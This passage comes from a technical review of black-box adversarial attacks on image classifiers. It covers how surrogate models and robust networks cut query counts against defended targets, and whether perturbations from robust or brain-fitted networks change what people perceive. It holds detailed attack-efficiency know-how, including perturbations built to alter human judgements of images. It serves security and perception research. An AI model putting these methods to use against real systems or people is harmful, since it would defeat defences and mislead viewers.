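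The same noise would make P-RGF give its surrogate too little weight. P-RGF estimates the length of the target's gradient from squared slopes along random directions, and noise inflates those squares. If the noise were ten times as large as a typical slope, the gradient would seem about ten times too long, and a surrogate's alignment of 0.05 would look like 0.005. P-RGF would then mix in random directions whose measurements contain almost no information.

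A larger step between queries might recover some of the lost success without a surrogate. The coarse grid alone beat the surrogate alone on two of the three defences. The comparison also leaves out Square Attack, which changes pixel values by the full budget and doesn't need to measure a small slope. The rise from 19.5% to 60.4% is therefore good evidence that a surrogate helps RGF when answers are noisy, but weaker evidence that an attacker needs one.

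Against the guided denoiser, by contrast, the surrogate raised success by only one percentage point without the grid, though it cut mean queries by 20%. A denoising network gives the same output each time and does not round its input, so small slopes should be easier to measure. This fits the noise explanation, but the denoiser test also used a different classifier.

### Query savings on adversarially trained networks

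Adversarial training changes the classifier, so the attacker can't recover the lost success just by estimating gradients more accurately. The table lists untargeted attacks on adversarially trained networks. Only rows with the same letter are comparable, because the groups differ in target networks, perturbation budgets, query limits or ways of counting. All $\ell_\infty$ budgets are about 8/255.

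| Group and target | Budget, query limit | Attack | Surrogate | Success | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ResNeXt-101, ImageNet | ℓ∞, 50,000 | NES | None | 29.7% | 26,526 |
| A | ℓ∞, 50,000 | AutoZOOM | None | 38.8% | 14,605 |
| A | ℓ∞, 50,000 | P-RGF | Robust ResNet-152 | 32.5% | 17,926 |
| A | ℓ∞, 50,000 | TREMBA | Robust ResNet-152 | 49.6% | 5,985 |
| B: ResNeXt, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 50,000 | NES | None | 32.2% | 24,521 |
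| B | ℓ∞, 50,000 | AutoZOOM | None | 33.7% | 14,870 |
| B | ℓ∞, 50,000 | P-RGF | Robust wide ResNet | 22.4% | 25,818 |
| B | ℓ∞, 50,000 | TREMBA | Robust wide ResNet | 42.7% | 2,528 |
| C: three CIFAR-10 networks | ℓ∞, 1,000 | Square Attack | None | 11.6–15.0% | 269–340 |
| C | ℓ∞, 1,000 | RGF | None | 8.4–9.3% | 259–281 |
| C | ℓ∞, 1,000 | P-RGF | Another robust network | 19.1–23.4% | 34–40 |
| C | ℓ∞, 1,000 | Bayesian optimisation | None | 20.4–26.1% | 180–354 |
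| C | ℓ∞, 1,000 | P-BO | Another robust network | 27.2–36.2% | 22–31 |
| D: ResNeXt-101, ImageNet | ℓ2 | SimBA | None | 89% | 2,824 |
| D | ℓ2 | SimBA-ODS | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 80% | 4,337 |
| D | ℓ2 | SimBA-ODS | Robust ResNet-152 | 98% | 1,066 |

Groups A and B come from Huang and Zhang, who again penalise only an attack's extra failures. If $s$ is an attack's success rate, $q$ its mean over successes, $s_{\max}$ the highest success rate in the comparison and $Q$ the query limit, the adjusted mean is

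$$q^* = \frac{(s_{\max} - s)\,Q + s\,q}{s_{\max}} .$$

This suits robust targets better than penalizing every failure, because many failures may be on images where no attack could succeed within the budget.

By this count, TREMBA used 77% fewer queries than NES on ImageNet and 90% fewer on CIFAR-10. With the same query budget, it used 85% to 93% fewer in untargeted attacks on undefended ImageNet networks. TREMBA therefore kept most of its query savings against adversarially trained networks, even though it failed on about half of the images instead of almost none.

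Working backwards through the formula gives a smaller saving on ImageNet. NES's successful attacks must have averaged between 10,000 and 11,000 queries, and TREMBA's between 5,000 and 6,000, a saving of slightly under half. On CIFAR-10, the averages were about 16,000 for NES and 2,500 for TREMBA. But these averages leave out failed attacks, which is unfair to TREMBA because it succeeded on many more images and probably on harder ones.

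NES is also a weak baseline here. AutoZOOM, which uses no surrogate classifier, did far worse than NES on undefended ImageNet networks but better on both robust targets. Huang and Zhang suspect that its smooth, large-scale perturbations suit robust networks better than ordinary ones. TREMBA's success rate was 11 percentage points higher than AutoZOOM's on ImageNet, with 59% fewer queries, and 9 points higher on CIFAR-10, with 83% fewer.

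Using the surrogate only to choose a starting point helped much less. Starting NES from a perturbation computed by projected gradient steps on the surrogate raised its success rate by three percentage points on ImageNet and less than one on CIFAR-10. Huang and Zhang also tried using gradient descent on the surrogate to improve TREMBA's first latent code before making any queries. This cut the adjusted mean from 5,985 to 4,771 on ImageNet but raised it from 2,528 to 4,994 on CIFAR-10.

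The conditions were close to ideal for a surrogate. On ImageNet, the surrogate and the target came from the same earlier study and used the same defence, adversarial training combined with denoising layers inside the network. On CIFAR-10, Huang and Zhang trained the target by the same method as the surrogate. An attacker without a similar robust model would probably save fewer queries.

#### When P-RGF stops making progress

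P-RGF succeeded less often than NES on the robust CIFAR-10 network, despite having a robust surrogate. Adversarial training may not be the main cause, because in the same paper P-RGF also did badly on undefended networks for MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. On one of them it succeeded about 40% of the time, compared with about 90% for NES.

P-RGF's successful attacks on the robust ImageNet network came early. The formula implies that they averaged at most about 1,100 queries, although the attack was allowed 50,000. The pattern is the same in Group C, where P-RGF's successful attacks averaged 34 to 40 queries, compared with 259 to 281 for RGF. P-RGF also succeeded more than twice as often as RGF. However, Bayesian optimisation without a surrogate succeeded slightly more often than P-RGF, because it kept finding adversarial examples later in the search.

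P-RGF's rule for skipping random queries could explain this. With 20 queries per estimate on a 32 by 32 colour image, P-RGF uses the surrogate's gradient alone once the estimated alignment exceeds about 0.11. The alignment between two robust networks might easily exceed that. An alignment of 0.11 helps a single step more than 20 random queries would, but it is far too low for an image on which the whole perturbation needs a cosine of 0.67. P-RGF could then keep stepping in a direction that will never be good enough, without making the queries that would improve it.

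#### How P-BO's saving depends on the failures

P-BO raised success by 7 to 10 percentage points over Bayesian optimisation without a surrogate. Its saving in queries depends almost entirely on how one treats the failures:

| Way of counting | Bayesian optimisation | P-BO | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks only | 180–354 | 22–31 | 88–91% |
| Failures beyond P-BO's charged at 1,000 | 385–548 | 22–31 | 94% |
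| All failures charged at 1,000 | 800–847 | 648–734 | 12–21% |

The last row mostly reflects images on which both attacks failed, and many of those may have no adversarial example. The middle row leaves them out, but it favours P-BO because it assumes that the only vulnerable images are those on which P-BO succeeded. If a better attack could succeed on more images, the queries P-BO used on them without success should count too.

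P-BO's success rate also gives an upper bound on the share of vulnerable images that the other attacks found. P-BO did best on one network, where it succeeded on 36.2% of images, so at least that many were vulnerable. Square Attack succeeded on 13.2%, which is at most 36% of the vulnerable images. On the other two networks, it found adversarial examples for at most 44% and 43% of the vulnerable images. On undefended CIFAR-10 networks, with the same budget and query limit, Square Attack had succeeded on about 94% of all images. A surrogate can therefore be considerably more useful against a robust target than against an ordinary one, provided that the surrogate is robust too.

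Much of P-BO's advantage probably comes from transfer, since its median was again 11 queries, only one more than its random start uses. The comparison did not include a plain transfer attack from the same robust surrogate.

#### Robust targets that return only labels

Hard-label attacks partly avoid the problem of missing adversarial examples because they don't need a fixed perturbation budget. A more robust target leads to a larger final perturbation instead of a failure.

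*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* tested Prior-OPT on networks trained with standard adversarial training or with TRADES, a variant that balances robustness against accuracy on clean images. The surrogates were also robust; those for ImageNet were ResNet-50s trained against perturbations of different sizes or under a different norm. Prior-OPT with two robust surrogates gave the best results on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

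On undefended CIFAR-10 networks, Prior-Sign-OPT was one of the two best attacks, and the paper names Prior-OPT's performance there as something to improve. Higher alignment between robust networks could explain why Prior-OPT did better on defended networks, since Prior-Sign-OPT makes poor use of a very good direction. This explanation is untested because the paper does not report the alignments for these attacks.

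### Why the surrogate should be robust too

Group D of the table, from Tashiro and colleagues' experiment, is the most direct test of how the surrogate's training affects the number of queries, because the target and the attack stay the same. With the robust surrogate, the attack succeeded on 98% of images, so nearly all of them were vulnerable, and the ordinary surrogate's lower success rate must come from a worse search. The two surrogates also differ in depth, but that alone is unlikely to explain why one greatly reduces queries and the other increases them.

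*RobustBlack* measured higher gradient alignment between robust networks, which could explain the difference. In the calculation for $R = 1.5$, extra alignment saves the most queries when alignment is already fairly high. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.3 saves 12% of the queries, and raising it from 0.3 to 0.6 saves two-thirds of the rest.

A robust surrogate does not guarantee a successful attack, though. In the *RobustBlack* experiments, adding one to the attacker's models raised the success rate by up to 6.42%, apparently in percentage points. The best attack on the strongest defence, a large Swin transformer, was BASES with a robust surrogate, which succeeded 12.5% of the time. If the 6.42-point gain was for this same attack, the robust surrogate roughly doubled its success rate. In its original targeted tests on undefended networks, BASES had succeeded on more than 95% of images. The 12.5%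 figure alone is not enough to judge the search, because it would be a strong result if a white-box attack reached 15% and a weak one if a white-box attack reached 60%.

#### Transfer between robust networks

Awad and colleagues compared surrogates at a perturbation budget of 16/255, eight times what their robust networks had trained against. Nearly every image should be vulnerable at that budget, because a white-box attack at 5/255 had already cut DenseNet-121's accuracy to 8%. Failures at 16/255 therefore come almost entirely from poor transfer.

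The robust networks all used "free" adversarial training, which repeats each batch of images four times and uses a single gradient calculation to update both the network's weights and the perturbations. It therefore needs much less computation than standard adversarial training. The surrogates were small members of four families (DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny), each in an ordinary and a robust version. The targets were eight larger networks, also in both versions.

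Awad and colleagues made the adversarial images with MIG. At each step, MIG averages the surrogate's gradients on 20 copies of the image, which range from nearly black to full brightness. It then multiplies the average by the image's pixel values and adds momentum from earlier steps. The attack did not query the targets. The table gives the targets' mean accuracy on 2,000 attacked images, so a lower figure means better transfer.

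| Surrogate | Robust targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

These figures include images that the targets would have got wrong anyway. The robust DenseNets, ResNets and original EfficientNets classify 61% to 69% of clean images correctly. If the robust targets average about 65%, attacks built on ordinary surrogates removed about a quarter of their correct answers, and attacks built on robust surrogates about four-fifths. A matched surrogate can therefore fool a robust target on most of the images it would otherwise classify correctly before the attacker sends any queries, at least with a large budget.

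The effect did not depend on a shared architecture, although similarity still helped. The target's accuracy fell to 9.0% when both networks were robust and convolutional, and to 12.0% when both were robust vision transformers. Attacks from some ordinary networks also transferred well to close relatives, such as from DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-201.

To explain the result, Awad and colleagues examined which pixels most affected the networks' predictions. In a photograph of an ostrich, a robust DenseNet-121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied more on feather texture and patches of background. They argue that robust networks learn features that other networks share, so a perturbation that disrupts those features transfers widely. This explanation is plausible, but a few example images are limited evidence. Their robust networks also shared a training method and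 budget, which could make them unusually similar.

They describe the result as a security paradox, because a network that resists attacks also helps people attack other networks. The added danger is probably modest, because attackers can train robust surrogates themselves and a perturbation budget of 16/255 is far larger than these targets were trained to withstand. Still, a developer who tests a robust model only with ordinary surrogates will overestimate its safety.

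#### Choosing a surrogate for an unknown target

Robust surrogates also transferred better to ordinary targets in this experiment, reducing the targets' accuracy to 26.6%, compared with 32.9% for ordinary surrogates. That conflicts with *RobustBlack*, where adapting the surrogate to a particular defence made attacks on ordinary networks less effective. It also conflicts with P-BO's results on undefended CIFAR-10 networks, where a robust surrogate raised the mean number of queries from below 20 to around 60.

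Differences in the strength of adversarial training may explain the gap. Awad and colleagues trained against changes of only 2/255, which might remove the sensitivities most specific to one network while keeping many that ordinary networks share. Stronger training could remove the shared ones too. However, the attacks also differ in their budgets and methods, and none of the experiments varies only the strength of the training.

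An attacker who doesn't know the target's training method can include both kinds of surrogate, as Tashiro and colleagues did. They chose between the two at random, but measuring which one works better would waste fewer queries. With the projection estimator, this would take one query along each surrogate's gradient at every step, and the attacker could then give the better one more weight.

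## Do model gradients transfer to human perception?

A person is also a black-box target, because researchers can show someone an image and record the answer but can't calculate a gradient. A surrogate model could reduce the number of images they have to show if changing an image along the surrogate's gradient also changes what people perceive. The experiments on this question are in effect pure transfer attacks, because researchers did not use people's answers to improve the search.

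For a person, the counterpart of a network's loss is the log-odds of an answer, the logarithm of the probability of that answer divided by the probability of all the others. As with a network, a small step along the transfer gradient changes the log-odds by an amount proportional to the alignment $\alpha$ times the length of the person's gradient. An experiment measures only this product, so a weak effect could mean that the surrogate is badly aligned or that people are insensitive to small changes in any direction. The person's sensitivity cancels out when an experiment compares two surrogates whose perturbations change the same images by the same small amount. The ratio of the two effects is then roughly the ratio of the alignments.

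Most of the evidence on people comes from three studies. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed each image for a fraction of a second. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) used smaller perturbations and let people look for as long as they liked. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) compared robust and ordinary networks. The studies used different norms, so the table gives each perturbation budget as the largest root-mean-square change in pixel values, on a scale of 0 to 255.

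| Study | Surrogate | Budget | Viewing time | People | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | Ten ImageNet networks | 32 | 63–71 ms, then a mask | 38 | 4–9 points more errors than with a flipped perturbation |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | Ensemble of networks | 2–16 | Unlimited | 389–396 per experiment | Predicted choice 3–7 points above chance |
| Gaziv and colleagues | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 20 | 200 ms | 119 in total | Almost none |
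| Gaziv and colleagues | Robust ResNet-50 | 20 | 200 ms | 119 in total | About 90% of answers leave the original category |

### Small effects from ordinary networks

Elsayed and colleagues placed a "retinal layer" in front of each network to make its gradients more relevant to the human eye. The layer blurs the image more towards the edges, as peripheral vision does, so the gradient excludes fine detail that a person looking at the centre could not see.

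People had to choose between two categories, such as cat and dog, and the perturbation pushed the networks towards the wrong one. A rapid series of high-contrast patterns followed each image to limit further visual processing. As a control, the researchers flipped the perturbation upside down before adding it to the image. This keeps its size and texture, but it no longer matches the picture. Flipped perturbations changed the predictions of two networks outside the ensemble on fewer than 1.5% of images, whereas the unflipped ones fooled those networks 57% to 89% of the time.

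People were less accurate with the real perturbation than with the flipped one in 61 of 91 cases, where each case is one person's results on one pair of categories. The figure of 4 to 9 percentage points in the table comes from the first experiment of Veerabadran and colleagues, which has the same design and numbers of participants, so both results probably describe the same data.

Extra errors don't prove that people perceived the intended category. Elsayed and colleagues therefore also used images for which neither answer was right, such as an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" when the choices were cat and dog. People chose the intended category more often than chance for all three pairs of categories. This is better evidence than extra errors that the direction of the perturbation matters, although the budget was slightly larger, at 40.

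A perturbation this large is plainly visible and may hide useful parts of the picture. When 50 other people did the cat and dog task without a time limit, they still made more errors with the real perturbation (13.5%) than with the control (8.9%). Veerabadran and colleagues accept that such masking could have caused some of the original effect.

To avoid the problem, they showed people two versions of the same photograph side by side and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. Both versions show the same object, so its true category can't settle the answer. In one experiment, one version had a perturbation towards "cat" and the other had the mirror image of that perturbation. In another, the two versions were perturbed towards different categories, and people saw such pairs with a question about each category. Someone who just preferred the cleaner image would choose it whichever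 question was asked, so this preference could not produce the effect.

People chose the image that the networks predicted more often than chance in every experiment and for every category, and the effect grew with the perturbation budget. At the smallest budget, where no pixel value moved by more than 2 steps out of 255, people chose the predicted image 52% of the time, while a network that wasn't used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. The network's shift from chance is about 22 times as large on the log-odds scale. Some of this gap must come from people's lower sensitivity and lapses of attention, so it doesn't show that alignment is 22 times worse.

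The perturbations biased people's judgements, but even at a perturbation budget of 16, people made relatively few errors when classifying a single perturbed image.

A similar experiment compared two networks of nearly equal accuracy, one convolutional and one based on self-attention, the mechanism in transformers. People made the predicted choice 51.5% of the time with the convolutional network's perturbations and 52.5% with the self-attention network's. These rates suggest that the self-attention network's alignment is about 1.7 times as high, but the difference could be due to chance ($p = 0.06$). When people compared the two networks' images directly, they clearly favoured the self-attention network's. Its perturbations follow the edges of objects more closely, which may make them more visible to people.

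Earlier work reported much stronger agreement between people and networks. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people a wide range of adversarial images, including synthetic patterns and photographs with a conspicuous patch, and found that people could often identify the network's label. But Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) argued in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that people were making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. When they controlled the choice of images and the answer options, agreement fell almost to chance. This criticism applies less to Veerabadran and colleagues, who used much subtler perturbations and ruled out several easy strategies with controls.

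### Larger effects from robust networks

Gaziv and colleagues made their perturbations with four ResNet-50s, one trained normally and three trained adversarially with $\ell_2$ budgets of 1, 3 and 10. People saw one image at a time and chose among nine animal categories. With a perturbation of length 30 from the network trained at budget 3, about 90% of answers differed from the original category. Perturbations of the same length from the normally trained network had almost no effect, so size alone cannot explain the result.

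Perturbations could also steer people toward a particular category, which they chose 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for a random guess. Blending the photograph with another from the target category did not work within the same budget. Success stayed above 50% for photographs from the internet and social media, which differed from the network's training data. In follow-up experiments on disruption, viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

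Elsayed and colleagues suggested that people with unlimited time might be more robust because the brain uses feedback between its visual areas, but left open whether people might still be vulnerable to perturbations that ordinary networks cannot find. The results from robust networks favour the second explanation, at least at this budget. Disrupting people at the same rate as a second robust network, trained from a different random start, still took a perturbation about twice as large.

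The amount of adversarial training also matters. Perturbations from the network trained at a budget of 1 affected people much less than those from the network trained at 3, and those from the network trained at 10 were slightly less effective per unit of change. A surrogate for people therefore needs more than slight robustness, and an ordinary surrogate is a poor match, as it is in attacks on robust networks.

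The experiments with ordinary networks are easy to reconcile with this. If the networks' gradients align slightly with people's, a side-by-side choice can reveal the alignment because nothing else favours either image. In a nine-way classification task, the evidence for the true category would outweigh such a small effect. A single ordinary ResNet-50 may also be less aligned with people than an ensemble.

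A perturbation of length 30 may really put a new animal in the picture, in which case people are right to change their answers. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, point out that with an $\ell_2$ budget above 20, an attacker can fool people by pasting in a target object. This weakens the claim that human perception is fragile. It matters less for choosing a surrogate, whose gradient only has to lead to images that people perceive differently. Still, the experiment shows only that robust gradients work much better than ordinary ones. It doesn't show that they beat every simple alternative, because pasting needs no surrogate and blending two photographs is a weak baseline.

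Gaziv and colleagues acknowledge that they tested mainly one architecture and one norm. They don't claim that robust networks find every small perturbation that would change human perception, or that the perturbations these networks predict always work.

### What fitting to brain data adds

Robust networks learn from labelled photographs alone. A model that also predicts brain activity might have gradients closer to those of human vision, but most experiments with such models have not measured what people perceive.

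In an early success, *Neural population control via deep image synthesis* (Bashivan et al., 2019) fitted a model based on AlexNet to recordings from V4, a mid-level area of the monkey visual system, and used it to design images. Some of these images made a chosen neuron respond more strongly than hundreds of naturalistic images did, and others excited one neuron while keeping its neighbours' activity low. The gradient of a model fitted to brain recordings can therefore transfer to real neurons. However, the experiment did not test perception, and it placed effectively no limit on how far the image could change.

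Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, took the next step and tested people. They recorded 22 face-selective neurons in one monkey while it looked at about 1,000 pictures, and fitted a linear model that predicted the neurons' responses from the features of a ResNet-101. To make a human face look like a monkey face, they changed it to minimise

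$$\|M(x) - P\|^2 ,$$

where $M(x)$ is the model's prediction for the 22 neurons and $P$ is their average recorded response to monkey faces. The largest budget was a root-mean-square change of 28 on greyscale images. People looked at each image for 1 or 1.5 seconds (the paper gives both figures) and had no tight deadline for answering.

At that level of pixel change, people called 64% of the altered human faces monkeys. Perturbations of the same size from an ensemble of 14 ImageNet networks were generally ineffective, as was degrading the image with noise, blur or scrambling, which had a success rate of at most 14%. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that neural data improve a surrogate model of human perception.

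However, the comparison doesn't show whether the neural data made the difference, because the attacks also had different objectives. The ensemble attack raised the score of the "monkey" class, while the neuron-fitted attack matched an average response to monkey faces. Matching the average features of monkey faces in the same ResNet-101, without any neural data, might have worked just as well, but none of the rival methods did this. The result also rests on 20 images per method, each judged by four or five people.

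The model's fit to the neurons was modest. Yuan and colleagues say in one place that it explained about 40% of the variance in the neurons' responses, and in another that its predictions had a correlation of 0.4 with those responses. Without a correction for noise, a correlation of 0.4 would mean the model explained only 16% of the variance. The images that changed 64% of people's answers made the monkeys' neurons respond as if to a monkey face only 19% of the time. The method's success with people may therefore come partly from the network's features as well as from accurate control of the neurons.

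The fitted model was clearly the best method only for turning human faces into monkey faces, the task where simply blending in a photograph worked least well. Blending in a photograph of a human face worked better than the model for turning monkey faces or random noise into human faces, succeeding with 77% and 94% of images respectively.

An attack also produces images unlike those used to fit the model. Models fitted to clean images predicted neurons' responses to perturbed images much less accurately, and this held for eight different networks. The models also generalised poorly from one category of clean images to another. Recording more responses to ordinary photographs may therefore improve a model's average score without making its gradient more useful in an attack.

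#### Brain data as a way to train robust networks

Other researchers have used brain data to train networks, mainly to improve the networks. Dapello and colleagues (2022) aligned networks with recordings from monkey inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing that supports object recognition. According to the paper's title, this improved both the networks' agreement with human behaviour and their resistance to adversarial attacks. Neither measure shows whether perturbations computed from the networks' gradients would change what people perceive. A network can agree with people about which photographs are hard to classify and still respond differently from people to small perturbations.

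Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, used fMRI recordings of people looking at photographs. They first trained a separate network to predict the activity of each of seven visual areas, because nobody had recorded responses to the many images needed to train a classifier. They then trained seven ResNet-18s, one for each area, to classify images and match that area's predicted activity at the same time.

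Networks guided by fMRI recordings from later visual areas resisted attacks better. The earliest areas, V1 and V2, gave the smallest improvement, and TO, an area on the side of the brain, gave the largest. Networks trained on mismatched images and brain responses did not improve, so the benefit came from the information in the recordings. TO also had the best fMRI signal, so it is hard to tell whether its position in the visual system or the quality of its data mattered more.

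These tests measured the networks' own robustness, and people did not classify the perturbed images. The guided networks also resisted perturbations made on an ordinary network, which suggests that their gradients differ from an ordinary network's, but not necessarily that they are closer to a person's. Shao and colleagues compared the guided networks with networks smoothed by weight decay, a common way of discouraging large weights, but that comparison is little evidence of how the guided networks would perform against an adversarially trained surrogate.

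Newer work has not closed this gap. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) compares models of the human brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes, some built on robust networks and others on ordinary ones. Only those built on robust networks had brain-like directions of sensitivity. This is encouraging for robust surrogates, but most of the analyses deliberately used changes too small for people to notice. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) is also about controlling neural activity.

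*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak and colleagues, 2025) compared 118 vision models. According to *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026), the more human-like models tended to resist $\ell_\infty$ attacks better, but the relationship depended on the measure of resemblance. Like the training experiments, this comparison concerns attacks on models rather than on people.

### Why a good fit may not give a useful gradient

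A model can predict people's responses well and still have the wrong derivatives. *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (2017) provides a way to test this. Suppose that an observer judges images from a noisy internal representation with Jacobian $J$. If the noise is Gaussian and equally strong everywhere, the smallest change that the observer can detect in a unit direction $u$ is at least

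$$T(u) = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{u^{\top} J^{\top} J\, u}} ,$$

where $\beta$ depends on the amount of noise. The direction with the lowest threshold is the model's prediction of the most visible change, and the direction with the highest threshold is its prediction of the least visible. Researchers can add both changes to a photograph at the same size and measure how easily people notice them.

The method revealed differences between models that ordinary tests missed. According to the summary in *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024), several models fitted the same database of human image-quality ratings equally well but predicted very different distortions. People's judgements of how severe those distortions were also varied widely. The experiments measured how visible the distortions were, not whether they changed the category people saw, but the same problem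 applies to surrogates. Fitting a model to people's answers constrains its outputs on the images tested, while an attack depends on how those outputs change in hundreds of thousands of directions.

#### What models ignore

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for image changes that a model ignores but people do not. They adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same activations at one layer of the model as a natural photograph. From that layer onwards, the model treats the resulting "model metamer" almost exactly like the photograph. If people ignored the same differences as the model, they should recognise the same object in both.

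In experiments with about 20 people each, participants sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They could usually recognise metamers from early layers, which look much like the original photographs. For standard networks, recognition fell almost to chance at the last layers, where many metamers look like noise. The same happened with networks trained without labels and networks trained to rely less on texture.

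Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, but those from the last layers remained harder to recognise than natural images. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was only 0.31, which could be chance. Across 26 visual models, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between models' scores for predicting brain activity and how well people recognised their metamers, after correcting for multiple tests. Choosing a surrogate by its brain score could therefore miss large differences in how recognisable the models' metamers are.

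As in ODS attacks, a surrogate can supply only directions to which it responds, so it misses any part of people's gradient that lies outside them. Metamers suggest that the missing part may be large, but they don't measure it near a photograph, because they start from noise and may end up far from the original. But a surrogate doesn't need to cover every direction. Robust networks have imperfect metamers, yet they can supply perturbations that change most people's answers.

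Feather and colleagues also found that when people could not recognise a network's metamers, other networks usually could not either. Much of what a network ignores is therefore specific to that network. This gives some reason to combine several surrogates, since one may respond to changes that another misses. The support is indirect, because the experiment did not use the metamers to construct attacks.

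The paper acknowledges that the metamer test has limits. A model that copied its input would pass, although it could not recognise anything. A model that fails may still have representations that the brain shares, but they cannot fully account for human recognition. The search for metamers, images that a model treats alike, might also favour some of them over others, which could distort comparisons between models.

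#### Accurate networks and human features

Attacks on more accurate networks are not more relevant to human perception. In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) attacked 283 networks using 1,000 ImageNet images and compared each perturbation with a map of the parts of the image that help people recognise the object. The maps came from ClickMe, a large project in which participants marked important features such as animals' faces and cars' wheels.

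More accurate networks needed larger perturbations, but those perturbations matched the human maps less well (the correlation between accuracy and match was −0.53). Perturbations for the most accurate network, with 89.6% accuracy, correlated slightly negatively with the maps (−0.15), while those for a network with 79.0% accuracy had a correlation of 0.38. Choosing the most accurate available network as a surrogate for people could therefore be a mistake.

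Linsley and colleagues' neural harmonizer is a partial remedy. It adds a term to the training loss that pulls the network's gradient maps towards the human ones. Attacks on these networks matched the human maps better than those on any other network, including adversarially trained ones. A harmonised ResNet-50 was also 14% more accurate than an adversarially trained one, but smaller perturbations were enough to fool it (average length 14.7, compared with 24.0).

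The researchers expect attacks on harmonised networks to affect people in a similar way, but they did not show people the attacked images. A human importance map shows only where a change might matter, not whether to brighten or darken a pixel, or what pattern would make a monkey look like a dog. In attacks on networks, knowing where to search saved far fewer queries than knowing which way to change the image. Harmonised networks are promising surrogates, but the maps alone can't show that the networks' gradients point in the right direction for changing what people see.

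#### Sensitive neurons and stable percepts

Guo and colleagues measured how strongly small perturbations could change the activity of 21 sites in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of monkeys. They fitted a network to the recordings, used it to design perturbations, and refitted it on the new responses over six days. To compare neurons with the units of artificial networks, they divided each change in response by how much that neuron or unit normally varied between clean images.

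The monkey's neurons were about a tenth as sensitive as units near the output of an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than the corresponding units of adversarially trained networks. The neurons could be more sensitive than these measurements show, because the researchers had to attack them through an imperfect model. An $\ell_2$ perturbation with a norm only slightly above 2.5 could make an average recording site respond to an image from its least preferred category as strongly as to one from its favourite.

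If IT neurons are less sensitive than ordinary networks but no more robust than adversarially trained ones, brain-guided networks that imitate these neurons could be more robust than ordinary networks without being more robust than adversarially trained ones.

A large change in a neuron may have no visible effect, which is a problem for a surrogate. In a separate test, 50 people tried to tell clean images from images with perturbations of length 1 designed for the monkey's neurons. They were right 51% of the time, where chance was 50%, even though perturbations of that size measurably affected the neurons. The test measured detection, so it doesn't show whether larger perturbations of this kind would change people's answers about the object.

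Guo and colleagues suggest two explanations. Human object recognition might be less robust than people assume, or the brain might correct the errors of individual neurons by pooling signals from many neurons or processing those signals further. Gaziv and colleagues later found support for the first explanation with larger perturbations, but the second could still hold for small ones. If it does, an attack that uses a surrogate fitted to individual neurons would waste much of its perturbation budget on changes that the rest of the brain cancels out. Fitting the surrogate to people's choices would avoid this, although each choice provides much less information than a recording from many neurons.

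#### Disagreements between robust networks

Robust networks can disagree about what an image shows. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses "controversial stimuli", images designed to make two models give sharply different answers. The experimenters made such images for all six pairings of four adversarially trained classifiers and asked people to classify them. A person's answer for any one image can match at most one of the two models. The paper concludes that robustness alone does not guarantee human-like categories.

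This is consistent with the robust ResNet-50's success in changing people's answers, because controversial stimuli are designed to make models disagree and are therefore a much harder test than an average over ordinary photographs. But the stimuli do show that a developer cannot assume every robust network's gradient will work on people.

### Brain-fitted and adversarially trained surrogates at equal budget

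No known published study compares a brain-fitted surrogate with an adversarially trained one by testing both on people at the same perturbation budget, though one may exist. Yuan and colleagues tested people and held the perturbation size constant, but compared their neuron-fitted model with ordinary networks. Gaziv and colleagues compared robust networks with an ordinary one, but fitted none of them to neural recordings. Linsley and colleagues compared networks trained on human data with adversarially trained ones, but used importance maps instead of people's responses and let the perturbation size vary.

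Comparing results across papers cannot replace testing both models under the same conditions. The neuron-fitted model changed 64% of answers in a choice between two kinds of face, while the robust ResNet-50 produced the targeted category 60% of the time in a choice among nine animals. The robust network had the harder task and a smaller allowed change to the image (a root-mean-square of 20, compared with 28), which counts in its favour. But the images, viewing times and attack objectives also differed, and turning a human face into a monkey's may be easier or harder than turning a dog into a crab.

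The two approaches also overlap. When Guo and colleagues looked for the best starting point for their model of IT, the same layer of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 came first on three separate criteria. A surrogate chosen for how well it predicts the brain may therefore be a robust network already. If it were then compared with an ordinary network, the effect of adversarial training would be wrongly attributed to the brain data.

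Separating the effect of robustness from that of fitting to brain data would take four surrogates with the same architecture: an ordinary network and a robust one, each with and without the fitting. All four would have to perturb the same photographs by the same amount, towards the same categories and with the same attack objective. Differences in people's answers would show whether brain data improve a robust surrogate's alignment with human perception or only make up for an ordinary surrogate's lack of robustness.

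## What human queries cost and what feedback could add

A query-based attack on human perception would use people's answers to decide which image to show next, instead of choosing every perturbation in advance. Whether this is practical depends mostly on how many answers it takes to detect the effect of a change to the image.

### Why human answers are noisy

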